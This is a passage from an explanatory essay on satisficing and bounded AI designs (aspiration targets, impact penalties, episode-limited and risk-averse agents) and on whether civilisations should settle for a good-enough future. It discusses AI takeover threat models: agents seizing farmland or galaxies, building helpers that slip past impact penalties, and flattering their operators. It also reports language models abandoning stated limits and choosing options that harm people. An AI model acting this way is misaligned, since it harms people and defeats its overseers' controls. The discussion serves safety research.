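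Suppose the agent has a target of exactly ten cheesecakes on average. If it uses the small oven, it can reach an expected total of anywhere from 4 to 8. If it uses the large oven, it can reach 12 to 20. The small oven seems safer, but the closest it gets to the target is 8. The agent therefore needs a second action to balance it, and the closest it can get with the large oven is 12. It gives each oven a probability of one half:

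½ × 8 + ½ × 12 = 10

The agent picks an oven at random with these probabilities and remembers its new target, which is either 8 or 12. Suppose it picks the large oven, and the cream delivery is equally likely to be good or bad. After a good delivery it can reach 14 to 24, and after a bad one 10 to 16. Its target of 12 was at the bottom of the old range, so its next target is at the bottom of the new one, which is 14 after a good delivery and 10 after a bad one. These again average 12. The agent keeps choosing actions and updating its target in the same way until the task ends.

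A target range gives the agent more freedom than a single target value. If any average from 9 to 11 is acceptable and the agent passes a range half as wide to its next step, it can aim for 7 to 8 with the small oven or 12 to 13 with the large one, and can use the small oven 60 per cent of the time. If it passed on the full width, it could use the small oven only half the time. Narrowing the range gives the agent more freedom in its current choice but less in later ones.

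Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals end up inside the target set if the model of the world is correct and the reference region overlaps the target at the start. An aspiration-based design would have helped Sally, the satisficer on the game show who could reach her target of nine paperclips only by becoming a maximiser. An agent with this design would set itself a target of eight paperclips for losing the toss and ten for winning it, then turn down the host's nine without rewriting itself.

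In the oven example, the preference for the small oven came from outside the cheesecake target. The algorithm allows such preferences because the agent can propose any action first, as long as it can balance that action with others. Dima and colleagues suggest several safety criteria for this choice. One is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it tried to or if it malfunctioned. When each action has only one possible result, this is the logarithm of the number of possible futures. A second oven that doubles the number of futures adds log 2, and a fleet of self-copying ovens adds far more. Another criterion is how far the agent departs from a default policy, which resembles a quantilizer's base and might be learned from people doing similar jobs.

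They advise against minimising these measures, since optimising a safety measure can also have unintended results. Their agent would instead choose at random, with safer actions more likely. They argue that a random action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way, which is reasonable only if most of the adequate actions are harmless.

A target of ten cheesecakes on average does not by itself prevent drastic action. Suppose there is no large oven, and the only way to make more than ten cheesecakes is to seize the region's farmland, after which any total from 12 to a trillion is possible. If the agent's first choice is again the small oven, which makes 8, it can average ten by seizing the farmland half the time and then making 12. The user can forbid this by adding a second quantity, which is 1 if the agent seizes the land and 0 if it doesn't, and requiring its expected total to be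 exactly zero. No plan can then average ten cheesecakes, and the agent can find this out before it starts. A limit of one in a million would not be strict enough, because it would still allow a two-in-a-trillion chance of seizing the land and making a trillion cheesecakes, which raises the average from 8 to 10. As with any list of targets, somebody has to think of the farmland in advance.

The guarantee also covers only averages. An agent with a target of ten could produce nothing half the time and twenty the other half, so Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that reduce this variation. More fundamentally, the agent needs a complete model of a finite world in which no state ever recurs. Their numerical experiments used small random worlds with two actions per step. They think machine learning could approximate the method where no such model exists, and they report encouraging preliminary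 results for a single quantity, but the proof wouldn't automatically apply to an approximation.

### Penalties for side effects

Dima and colleagues use their safety measures to choose among actions that already fit the target. An impact penalty instead subtracts the measure from the agent's score:

Score(a) = U(a) − λ × Impact(a)

Here λ sets how much the penalty counts. For attainable utility preservation, the approach that Turner discussed on AXRP, a simple measure of impact over a set of other goals is

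Impact(a) = average of |Vᵢ(a) − Vᵢ(nothing)|

where Vᵢ(a) is the best the agent could do at goal i after taking action a, and Vᵢ(nothing) is the best it could do after taking no action. Suppose the other goals are painting fences, counting stars and brewing tea, each scored from 0 to 1. Baking in an existing kitchen might change these scores by 0.01 on average, and taking over the planet by 0.6. None of these goals has anything to do with human welfare, yet the penalty picks out the takeover, because control of a planet helps with nearly everything. The usefulness of power, which normally makes it tempting, also makes it easy to detect.

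The protection an impact penalty gives depends on the rest of the score. If U is capped at 1 and doing nothing scores zero, any λ above about 1.7 makes the takeover score less than zero, so the agent would rather do nothing. If U counts cheesecakes without limit, enough cheesecake will always outweigh the penalty, which never exceeds λ. A cap that fails on its own can therefore work quite well with an impact penalty.

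The penalty measures what the agent itself could do, so it can still miss what a helper does. The agent might build a helper that ignores the agent's orders and makes cheesecake elsewhere. If the agent's own abilities stay about the same, so does its penalty, whatever the helper does to the galaxy. A penalty on every change to the world would catch the helper, but it would also penalise a medical AI system for curing a patient. Designers would then have to say which changes matter, a problem close to the one that impact penalties are meant to avoid.

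### Agents whose aims end with the episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that still maximises reward, but with a limit on what it can gain. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room. The agent maximises only the reward in the current episode, and it can't affect the outside world until the door opens. By then it has received all the reward it can get, so taking over the world would not increase its reward.

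The sealed room matters as much as the time limit, because an agent whose goal covers only what happens before midnight can still do a lot of damage by then if it has an internet connection.

The agent learns partly by handing some episodes over to a human mentor, who chooses the actions. The probability of a handover, p, is proportional to how much the agent expects to learn from it, up to a maximum of 1. Since the agent hands over with probability p and then learns an amount proportional to p, each episode teaches it, on average, at least an amount proportional to p². The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it can learn only a finite amount. The sum of p² over all episodes must therefore be finite, which means that p shrinks towards zero and the agent hands over less and less often. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor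 would, and they expect it to earn vastly more.

These proofs require the true description of the world to be among those the agent considers, so the agent would have to simulate the entire world and many alternative worlds. Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm "not remotely tractable". Its value is as a counterexample to the idea that any general intelligence would seek power. The title includes "asymptotically" because the agent becomes unambitious only in the limit. Early on, it could wrongly believe, for instance, that events outside the room affect its reward.

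An agent that seeks a high reward from its human operator has an incentive to tell the operator what they would like to hear, whether or not it's true. Cohen and colleagues say that the operator is there to widen the range of tasks, not as a safety measure. If the operator leaves with a persuasive plan for a bakery and carries it out, the consequences come too late to affect the agent's reward, so the agent has no incentive to make them either good or terrible. The agent also can't run the bakery itself, which is a considerable drawback for anyone who wants an AI system to do more than give advice.

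### Risk aversion about resources

An agent that has to work in the outside world might still be a poor candidate for conquest if it dislikes gambling. Suppose x is the amount of money or other resources it controls, and its utility is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/s)

with s at $1 million. This curve has a ceiling of 1. Suppose the agent has a 90 per cent chance of seizing a galaxy and will otherwise end up with nothing. Success is worth almost exactly 1, so the attempt is worth 0.9. A certain payment of $2.3 million is worth the same, and the agent will accept anything above that to leave the galaxy alone. The size of the galaxy makes no difference. An agent with linear value would demand nine tenths of a galaxy.

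The same curve still lets the agent do ordinary work sensibly. It is nearly straight for small sums, so the agent values a coin flip between $1,000 and nothing at only about 12 cents less than the average of $500. Because the curve is exponential, the agent's attitude to a given gamble also doesn't depend on how much it already owns, so developers don't need to know its wealth to predict what it will accept.

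But the payment has to be believable. If the agent thinks the developer will keep its promise with probability r, the offer is worth at most r, however large the sum. When the takeover has a 90 per cent chance of success, no offer will deter the agent unless r is above 0.9. Risk aversion could even make a distrustful agent more likely to attempt a takeover, since it may want control to protect what it has. Copies also raise the cost. If a million copies plan a takeover together and each has its own utility curve, the developer has to offer each of them $2.3 million, or $2.3 trillion in all.

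Developers would also need a way to give a trained system this curve. Writing down a formula for diminishing returns, or describing it in a prompt, doesn't ensure that the system will act on it.

### Do language models keep a quantity in range?

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model was given four simple management tasks in plain text and did ten runs of 100 steps on each task. At each step the model received the rules, the current figures, the rewards for its last action and the full history of the run, and it replied with one or two whole numbers.

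In the simplest task, the model had to keep one quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. The model earned one point for each unit it consumed, but whenever the quantity was outside an acceptable band, the model lost ten points for each unit of distance from the target. Both models mostly did well.

With two such quantities, each with a target of 100, both models often pushed one far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini raised its consumption of the second quantity by about five units at a time, with a few interruptions, and was consuming 325 units at step 99. The quantity finished 10,978 above its target. By then, the model was gaining a few hundred points per step for consumption and losing about 110,000 in penalties. In another run, it kept both quantities under control for about 40 steps before one began to climb.

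A different task tested diminishing returns. The model could harvest up to ten units a step, split between two goods. The reward for each good rose with the logarithm of its total harvest, and a penalty applied if the two totals drifted apart. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with sensible splits, shifted gradually towards the first good, and put everything into it from step 11. The final totals were 1,076 and 154. The last ten units of the first good earned about 0.9 points, whereas ten units of the second would have earned about 6.3, and the penalty for the imbalance was 460 points a step. Explicitly telling the model in the prompt to balance the two goods improved performance, but some runs still failed in the same way.

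Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures resemble runaway optimisers. The models did end up pushing a single number higher and higher, but this ruined their scores, whereas the cheesecake maximiser takes the galaxy because doing so raises its score. A competent maximiser given the same rewards as the models would have kept both quantities in range.

The remaining task also fits the label poorly. The model harvested a resource that regrew each step, up to a limit of 20 units, and regrew faster if more was left. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much. GPT-4o mini let the resource reach its limit and then took too little. At the end of one run it was still repeating a cycle of two, three and four units, although under the task's formula it could have taken five at every step indefinitely.

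Repetition would explain this cycle, and perhaps the runaway cases too. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may be continuing the pattern of their own recent answers instead of following the instructions, and a series such as 15, 20, 25, 30 is easy to continue. They also suggest that the models fall back on maximising when uncertain, or that training which adds up rewards linearly encourages them to put everything into one objective. The tasks can be done without the history, so hiding it would help separate the repetition explanation from the other two. The abstract of *BioBlue* does not explain why the runaway pattern appears only when there are several objectives.

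It's also hard to say how common the failures are, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose read the logs by hand and publish examples without overall failure rates. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, defend this by pointing out that averages hide the pattern. One run may drift towards the first objective and another towards the second, at different times, so the average looks balanced. This is a good reason to look at individual runs, but they could still count how many failed, and that would help.

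Models have also broken down in longer tests. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model broke down in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to the model's working memory filling up.

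*ManagerBench* (2025) is closer to the worry about competent agents. It gives models management decisions in which the option that best serves the operational goal harms people. Many models chose the harmful option, although they largely agreed with human judges about which option did more harm. That fits Yudkowsky's point that a system can understand what people want without caring about it. But a single choice between two options doesn't test whether a model would keep maximising a quantity.

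Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini are small models from 2024, and newer systems may well pass all four BioBlue tasks. A pass would show that a system can follow a bounded objective when the objective is clear and following it is rewarded. It would be weak evidence of how a far more capable agent would behave if it could gain by exceeding its limits or could recognise a test. The failures are more useful for designing tests, because they show that a model can state a limit correctly and respect it for 40 steps before abandoning it. A short test of a quantilizer or a risk-averse agent built on a language model could easily miss this problem.

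### Whether rational agents have to maximise

An older doubt about all these designs is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would abandon them. If rationality requires maximising expected utility, an aspiration-based agent is making a mistake that a better reasoner would correct. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that rationality does not require maximising expected utility.

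The usual case for maximising is that agents who don't maximise can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers a fresh cheesecake to a stale one but can't rank either against a concert ticket, which is different from being indifferent. It starts with the fresh cheesecake, swaps it for the ticket, and then swaps the ticket for the stale cheesecake. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with something worse than it started with. The standard conclusion is that a rational agent must be able to rank every pair of options, which is one of the conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

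Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following work by Elliott Thornley and others, reply that the agent can avoid the loss simply by never accepting something worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent gave up the fresh cheesecake, so it refuses the stale one and keeps the ticket. It doesn't need to rank every option or have preferences that a utility function could represent.

They add that for many utility functions, no agent with realistic computing power could work out exactly which choices maximise utility, so an agent may do better with an approximation. Calling an agent a utility maximiser also predicts very little without further assumptions about its utility function, because the description fits almost any behaviour, even doing nothing.

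This argument seems to answer the claim that restraint is irrational, but it doesn't show that agents with gaps in their preferences are safe. An agent might be unable to rank concerts against cheesecake and still always prefer more galaxies of cheesecake to fewer. The argument allows for designs like Dima and colleagues', but their safety has to come from the details of the design.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour AI systems that work like tools, whose goals apply only to a particular task and place. A route planner stops when it finds a route or runs out of time. It has no preference for running longer, because it has no representation of itself or of the world in which someone could switch it off. They think developers could perhaps build even economically transformative systems by combining such tools. They acknowledge that many companies want general-purpose assistants that stay active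 across many tasks and know a good deal about the world, and such assistants wouldn't be limited this way by default.

Commercial pressure is a more serious obstacle than the theory of rationality, because customers pay developers for performance. Suppose the scores of a quantilizer's base plans follow a bell curve. Lowering q from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the score of its average plan from about 2.7 to about 3.4 standard deviations above the base average. This increases the improvement over the base by about a quarter, but it raises the ceiling on expected harm tenfold. The developer benefits from the better performance, while much of the harm may fall on other people.

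The pressure to choose a small q is stronger for some users than for others. A bakery owner wants a reliable supply of cheesecake and would probably pay extra for a system that never does anything startling, especially if the owner is liable for any damage. A trading firm that keeps all its system's profits but pays only a small part of the cost of a crash has much less reason to ask for a large q.

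## Whether a civilisation should aim for a future that is good enough

A human civilisation could fill the universe with a trivial good, even without a badly designed machine, if it were wrong about what is valuable and confident enough to act on that belief everywhere. Its citizens might vote to fill galaxies with blissful mice, for example, and never realise their mistake. Settling for a good enough future would limit the damage, because a civilisation that stops after one galaxy can waste only that galaxy, but it would also limit the benefit if the citizens were right.

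### Slote's case for enough

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. Consequentialists have usually taken this to mean that the right act is the one with the best consequences. In "Satisficing Consequentialism" (1984), the philosopher Michael Slote argued that this doesn't follow, and that an act could be right because its consequences are good enough, even if the agent could have done better.

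One of Slote's examples is a man who sells his house to the first person to offer the good price he had in mind, without waiting to see whether anyone would pay more. *We Are Optimizers*, a critical review of arguments for satisficing, distinguishes two reasons he might have. An instrumental satisficer takes the offer because he has better uses for his time than haggling. Hardly anyone objects to that, since he is making the best of his life as a whole. A genuine satisficer would take the offer even if he had no use for the time saved, and Slote needs this stronger case.

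*We Are Optimizers* tests satisficing with a case that leaves no practical reason to accept a lower offer. A seller called Moe has five offers, each 20 per cent higher than the one before. He can accept any of them at any time, the buyers will keep their word, and he cares only about the price. If the lowest offer is $100,000, the fourth is $172,800 and the fifth is $207,360. A common objection to taking the fourth is that whatever makes it good makes the fifth better. The paper agrees that Moe should take the fifth, but argues that this objection assumes what it has to prove, since a genuine satisficer denies that more money always gives him a better reason to accept. It argues instead that Moe can't explain why he turned down the third offer. If he says that the fourth is 20 per cent higher, he should prefer the fifth to the fourth for the same reason.

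Moe can answer that the third offer falls short of a fair price and the fourth doesn't. But then he needs a reason for drawing the line there, and it can't be that more money is better. Slote later replied that a choice can be rational even if the person can't justify it to people with a different outlook. Someone who thinks moderation is a virtue will be content with modest wealth that wouldn't satisfy someone who loves money. *We Are Optimizers* objects that almost any choice would count as rational by such a loose standard, including that of a worker who is going blind from overwork but still insists on making as much money as possible.

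It's also hard to tell from behaviour alone whether someone is really satisficing. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan describes being on holiday on the Italian Riviera and turning down a trip to Rome, although she would have been happier there. *We Are Optimizers* adds numbers to her example. Suppose seven days remain, a day on the Riviera is worth 10 units of enjoyment and a day in Rome is worth 12. The journey takes a day, and its hassle subtracts 2 units. Going to Rome is worth 6 × 12 − 2 = 70, and staying is worth 7 × 10 = 70. One more unit of hassle would make staying the best choice and one less would make it second best, but in both cases an observer would see only that she stayed.

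It might be equally hard to tell whether a civilisation that stops expanding is satisficing. Citizens who stop because they love wild, empty galaxies or admire restraint are choosing the future they rank highest. Slote's view applies to citizens who think that filling a second galaxy would make the future better, could fill it without sacrificing anything, and still choose not to.

### A rule for when to stop looking

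Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, sees little reason for someone who has already ranked the options to take a lower one just because it's satisfactory. But people usually have to look for their options, and he thinks satisficing makes sense as a rule for when to stop looking. In a cafeteria, a satisficer takes the first meal that is tasty and nutritious enough. An optimiser keeps looking until the line ends or time runs out, then takes the best meal found.

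A subtler optimiser also counts the cost of looking. Let p be the chance that more searching turns up something better, g the gain if it does, and c the cost of the search. The subtle optimiser stops when

p × g < c

A satisficer may end up with the same meal as a maximiser without knowing p, g or c. It needs to know only the threshold and the value of the best option so far.

Schmidtz distinguishes satisficing from having modest wants. Someone who would be satisfied with nothing less than a million dollars by the age of thirty can be a satisficer, and someone with simple tastes can be an optimiser. Similarly, a civilisation could decide that half the reachable universe was enough and stop there, while the residents of a single village could spend centuries perfecting village life. The size of a "good enough" future therefore depends on where somebody sets the threshold.

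In everyday life, satisficing about small things usually serves a larger aim. House buyers limit the time and money they spend searching because they want other things from life too. Schmidtz thinks that people who try to make their whole lives go as well as possible will often satisfice. Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford University, made a related point about utilitarianism (the form of consequentialism that counts only wellbeing) in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. Utilitarianism is a standard for judging acts, but it doesn't require people to apply that standard to every decision. Someone who tries to work out each morning which cereal and what chewing speed would bring the most happiness will probably end up less happy than someone who just eats breakfast.

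This defence is weaker for more important choices. Schmidtz says that people have more reason to satisfice when they care little about the gap between a satisfactory option and the best one, as when choosing toothpaste. The gap between a satisfactory future and the best one may be larger than in any other choice. The choice of an entire future also isn't part of a larger plan that would suffer if people spent too long on it.

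But Schmidtz also thinks that maximising often needs information people don't have. He imagines choosing between fighting for a cause and staying with a family that needs him. His friends tell him to multiply probabilities by utilities, and he replies that he has "nothing but question marks" to plug into the calculation. A civilisation choosing between bliss and friendship for the next trillion years is no better informed. He advises people who don't know exactly what they are looking for to set a time limit and then take whatever they like best. For a civilisation, that would mean searching for a long time before settling on anything, rather than accepting the first pleasant future it finds.

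### Preventing good for no reason

More embarrassingly, satisficing permits people to prevent good things for no reason, as the philosopher Ben Bradley argued in "Against Satisficing Consequentialism" (2006). Suppose a future counts as good enough if it has one galaxy full of flourishing lives. The Milky Way is already full of them, and automatic probes are about to make a second galaxy just as good. Somebody can destroy the probes by pressing a button, and nobody would gain anything from it. The theory permits this because the future would still have one flourishing galaxy.

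Raising the threshold to two galaxies would still allow someone to throw away a third galaxy. Setting it at 90 per cent of the best available outcome would allow them to throw away the remaining 10 per cent, which is two billion galaxies if 20 billion are within reach and value is linear in the number of galaxies.

Satisficers have tried to avoid this by allowing people to do less than the best only when doing better would require a personal sacrifice. This restriction fits one of the main motives for the theory, that ordinary consequentialism seems to require people to give up nearly everything they have. Bradley considered versions with this restriction and concluded that they fail too. In the case of the probes, if their lights spoil somebody's view of the night sky, leaving them alone is a sacrifice for that person. The theory would then allow that person to prevent a galaxy of flourishing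 lives for the sake of a nicer view.

Limiting the effort that morality can demand seems to work better. People would have to make a reasonable effort and do the most good that this effort allows. Pressing the button takes more effort than leaving it alone and does less good, so it would be wrong under this theory. But satisficers would then still be maximising, only within a limit on effort. A civilisation would also have little excuse for stopping early, because expansion may take hardly any effort. Bostrom noted that one successful self-replicating probe could be enough to begin settling a large part of the universe.

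A satisficer could instead add a separate rule against destroying or blocking good things. The citizens would then be free not to send any probes, but once the probes were on their way, it would be wrong to stop them without a good reason. Many people think there is a moral difference between failing to create something good and preventing it. But the rule isn't part of the idea that good enough is enough, so it would need its own defence.

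A more radical response is to stop dividing acts into permitted and forbidden ones. Ord described this view, scalar consequentialism, to 80,000 Hours. Suppose someone can save one life, 99 lives or 100 lives. A traditional utilitarian says that only saving 100 is right. A scalar consequentialist says that saving 99 is nearly as good and that the serious mistake would be to save only one. This avoids Bradley's objection, because no rule permits anyone to press the button, and pressing it is worse than leaving it alone by the value of a whole galaxy. But by the same reasoning, stopping at one galaxy when a civilisation could fill billions is much closer to saving one life than to saving 99.

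### Doing most of the good

Ord's interview followed the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he was making money to give it away. Ord said he didn't know what had motivated Bankman-Fried, but the case had led him to think about what goes wrong when people try to maximise value according to a single moral theory.

Ord expects the pursuit of any goal to do the most good at first and the most damage at the end. Someone who takes up running gets fitter and happier at first. If faster times become the only thing that matters, the runner may lose a career and several friendships for the last few seconds of improvement. People first pick the options that help their goal a lot and harm little else, which leaves options that help only slightly and ruin other things. Ord says the same happens with government targets for hospital waiting times, which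 work well until staff begin to sacrifice the quality of care to meet them.

This matters even to somebody who is fairly sure that only happiness counts. Suppose a civilisation can reach 99 per cent of the possible happiness while leaving people free, and can get the last 1 per cent only by controlling everyone's lives completely. It is 90 per cent confident that only happiness matters. It gives the other 10 per cent to a view that scores the free society at 80 out of 100 and the controlled one at zero. If the two scales are comparable, the expected values are

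free society: 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 80 = 97.1

controlled society: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

The free society does better unless the civilisation's confidence in the second view falls below about 1.2 per cent.

Rob Wiblin, interviewing Ord, suggested replacing the slogan "doing the most good" with "do most of the good that you can". Ord liked the idea, though he thought it needed better marketing. His own version is to strive for excellence, not perfection. He also mentioned a warning from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, that maximisation is perilous. In a 2022 post, published about two months before FTX collapsed, Karnofsky argued that maximising one thing means putting everything else aside, which is a terrible idea unless you are very sure you have picked the right thing.

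Hardly anyone could be sure enough about what to do with a galaxy. Karnofsky was writing about people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Those people have friends, laws and institutions that can stop them. But if a civilisation mistakenly turned every star it could reach into happy mice, nobody would be left to point out the mistake.

Ord's advice is much more demanding than Slote's, however. Wiblin took "most" to mean more than half of what a person could achieve. If value is linear and 20 billion galaxies are within reach, a civilisation that follows the advice must still make good use of more than 10 billion of them, which is far more than settling for a pleasant life on one planet. Even doing 99 per cent of the good would leave 200 million galaxies for other purposes or for none, which is generous room for other people's values.

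### Humble futures beside grand ones

In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg said that civilisations trying to maximise utility would probably expand very fast, because most utility functions treat more as better. A civilisation with a satisficing mindset could decide that it needs only a lot of galaxy clusters to run at pure happiness, not all of them, because value levels off after a while. Strictly speaking, that describes a maximiser with diminishing returns, since the last clusters would add very little. A true satisficer would stop once it had enough, even if the remaining clusters would add as much value as the first.

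Sandberg also spoke up for people who have no interest in moving galaxies and want something like a small English village, where their friends play cricket and they have tea with the vicar. He thinks this is quite close to most people's idea of a good life, and nobody needs a galaxy for it. His blog post *What kinds of grand futures are there?* lists "modest futures" among good outcomes, alongside spreading life to other worlds, ending suffering and developing minds that can think far deeper thoughts. In a modest future, people live idyllic lives, perhaps with nearly perfect justice, and don't do anything really weird.

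He doesn't want everybody to live like this. He argues that people are so uncertain about ethics that they should hedge, with some living in humble futures while others terraform planets. He told Hear This Idea that a trillion identical villages would probably not be much better than a smaller number, because the extra ones would add nothing new. He thinks variety is good in itself, even in an ecosystem that nobody ever sees, though he admits that nobody has a good way to measure it.

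Sandberg also favours variety because people may not have discovered everything worth having. The early universe was hot plasma, with nothing that could enjoy or suffer. Life came later, then consciousness, and then creatures that cared about justice. He sees no reason why the process should have ended with humans. People today might be like primordial slime that considers photosynthesis the greatest good and has no idea that awareness is possible. If he is right, a civilisation that commits all its matter to the best good it currently knows will lose whatever it would have discovered later. But the villagers, who have stopped looking, might never discover it either.

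Sandberg uses the Amish, who live in a deliberately humble society inside the United States, as a model for how the two could coexist. American law protects them, although most Americans want a very different life. This is some evidence that a grand society can tolerate a humble one. But the United States would gain little by taking Amish farms, and its courts can hear a complaint within a human lifetime. A village protected by an interstellar civilisation would depend on that civilisation's goodwill for much longer.

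### What stopping early would cost

*What kinds of grand futures are there?* roughly estimates that the solar system could support at least 10 trillion people, the Milky Way at least 10^29, and other galaxies at least 10^38. Taken at face value, these minimums mean that a civilisation that filled the Milky Way and then stopped would have a billionth of the population it could have had.

How much this loss matters depends on how value scales with resources. The table shows how much of the possible value a civilisation would keep if it stopped after one galaxy out of a billion. In each formula, r is the number of galaxies.

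| How value grows | Formula | Share of possible value kept |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | r | 0.0000001% |
| Square root | √r | 0.003% |
| Logarithmic | log(1 + r) | 3.3% |
| Bounded, halfway to the ceiling at one galaxy | r / (r + 1) | 50% |

If value grows in proportion to resources, a civilisation that stops at one galaxy forgoes nearly all the value it could have achieved. Even if value grows only with the square root of resources, so that doubling it takes four times the resources, stopping at one galaxy still loses over 99.99 per cent. Stopping early loses little only if value has a ceiling, or something close to one, and a single galaxy is enough to get most of the way to it.

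Caution doesn't rescue a low threshold either, if value is linear. Suppose the civilisation is 60 per cent confident that what it spreads is good, worth +1 per galaxy, and thinks that otherwise it is bad, worth −1. Each galaxy then has an expected value of

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2

and this is as true of the billionth galaxy as of the first, so it should fill them all. If the bad possibility were ten times worse, each galaxy would have an expected value of −3.4 and it shouldn't fill even one. Expected value never recommends stopping somewhere in the middle, unless the value of another galaxy depends on how many are already full.

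Anyone who finds it obvious that one flourishing galaxy would be enough therefore probably thinks that value levels off, or that nobody has a duty to create extra happy people. They are probably not a linear maximiser who is willing to settle for less. Value levelling off and the absence of a duty to create happy people are both respectable positions in ethics, and a person who holds either can defend a small future directly, without claiming that it's fine to choose a future they consider worse.

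### Splitting resources between two candidate goods

A civilisation could reduce the risk of filling the universe with the wrong thing by dividing its resources. Suppose it has two candidate goods, gives the first a 60 per cent chance of being the one that matters and the second a 40 per cent chance, and thinks that the other is worthless. Let x be the share of resources that goes to the first good. If value is linear and the best possible outcome has a value of 1, the expected value is

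EV(x) = 0.6x + 0.4 × (1 − x)

Giving all the resources to the first good yields an expected value of 0.60. Splitting them 60–40, to match the civilisation's confidence in each good, yields 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Hedging does worse on average because moving a galaxy from the first good to the second replaces a 60 per cent chance of doing some good with a 40 per cent chance of doing the same amount.

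Now suppose that value grows as the square root of resources:

EV(x) = 0.6 × √x + 0.4 × √(1 − x)

Backing the first good alone still yields 0.60, but the 60–40 split yields 0.72. The first galaxies devoted to each good now add far more value than the last ones, so a civilisation that puts everything into one good uses most of its resources where they add least. The best split, about 69–31, yields less than 0.005 more than 60–40, so a civilisation with this kind of value can get nearly all the benefit of hedging without precise probabilities.

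In this example, hedging raises expected value only because returns diminish. If value is linear, people can still prefer to hedge if they care about more than the average outcome. Backing the first good carries a 40 per cent chance of getting nothing, whereas the 60–40 split guarantees at least 0.4. Ord told 80,000 Hours that approaches more averse to risk than maximising expected value have some credibility. A satisficer who wanted to be sure of 0.4 would also choose the split. The split lowers expected value by 0.08, which is a lot if it stands for 8 per cent of everything a civilisation could achieve.

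Sandberg's proposal requires far fewer resources, because the villagers need so little. Suppose the civilisation is 90 per cent confident in a linear view on which only the grand project matters, and 10 per cent confident in a humble view on which a future scores 1 if a single unspoilt world of good lives survives and 0 if it doesn't. Converting everything, including Earth, has an expected value of 0.90. Leaving the solar system to the villagers takes one star system out of roughly 10^22 from the grand project and raises the expected value to almost exactly 1. This hedge works because returns on the humble view diminish as sharply as they could, with the first world providing all the value and further worlds adding none.

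Both calculations treat a score of 1 as equally important on each view. This isn't guaranteed, just as it isn't in the comparison of bounded and unbounded views that Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss. A believer in the grand project might reply that its success would be worth 10^22 times as much as the villagers' entire world, in which case the expected loss from sparing the villagers is about nine times the expected gain. Even then, the loss is a tiny share of what the grand project could achieve, and a civilisation that cared at all about being wrong could easily accept it.

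Hedging between two grand projects is harder, because each could use all the resources available. Sandberg told Hear This Idea that if nobody can work out whether to fill the universe with happy minds, pleasant villages or deep thought, a civilisation could do all three in different galaxy clusters. The expansion of the universe would eventually carry the clusters so far apart that they couldn't affect one another. He sees this separation as an advantage, especially if someone in one cluster plans dangerous physics experiments.

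### Waiting until people know more

Splitting the universe makes sense when a civilisation has to act before it knows what is valuable, but it may be able to wait. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe, then undertake a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible on a cosmic scale.

For the first few thousand years, a civilisation still reflecting on its goals might look just like a satisficing one, because both would live well in a small region and leave the other galaxies alone. But the satisficing civilisation has followed Schmidtz's stopping rule and ended its search once it found a future that was good enough, whereas the reflecting one could later decide to fill the universe, fill half of it or stay at home for good.

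Waiting does reduce the number of people who could ever live. Bostrom estimated this loss in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) by counting the people who could live around unsettled stars. On his most conservative assumptions, each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for a hundred trillion human lives. If minds can run on computers, the figure is about 10^29 lives a second.

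These losses from taking time to reflect are huge in absolute terms but a minute share of the total at stake. Ord estimates that humanity loses about one five-billionth of the universe it could affect each year, because cosmic expansion keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. At that rate, a thousand years of reflection would mean losing 0.00002 per cent of the total, and a million years would mean losing 0.02 per cent. Bostrom drew a similar conclusion from his own figures, arguing that for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

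The example of the two goods shows how little reflection has to achieve. Under linear value, a civilisation that acts at once backs the first good and expects 0.60. Suppose it waits a thousand years and has a probability q of finding out which good really matters. If it doesn't find out, it backs the first good anyway. Its expected value is

(1 − 0.0000002) × (0.6 + 0.4q)

which beats 0.60 if q is more than about one in three million. With an even chance of finding the answer, the expected value is almost 0.80. Unlike hedging, then, reflection can pay even when returns don't diminish.

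The risk of catastrophe at home during the wait matters far more than the lost galaxies. If the chance of extinction or permanent tyranny is 0.1 per cent per century, the risk over a thousand years is about 1 per cent, which is 50,000 times the loss from cosmic expansion. If acting at once would avoid that risk, q must be at least 1.5 per cent for waiting to be worthwhile. That still seems a low threshold for a thousand years of research to meet. It might not be low in a more dangerous world, which is why Ord puts safety before reflection.

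Spreading out might make the wait safer. Sandberg studied how long past civilisations lasted and found that their risk of collapse didn't rise with age, which suggests to him that they mostly fell through bad luck. He told 80,000 Hours that the best protection is probably to have several civilisations, so that if one collapses, the others can resettle the space. But a message from one side of an intergalactic civilisation to the other could take a billion years, so people would have to agree on the important rules before anybody left. A few settlements around nearby stars would offer some protection against disaster, and messages between them would take years or decades, so everyone could still take part in the discussion.

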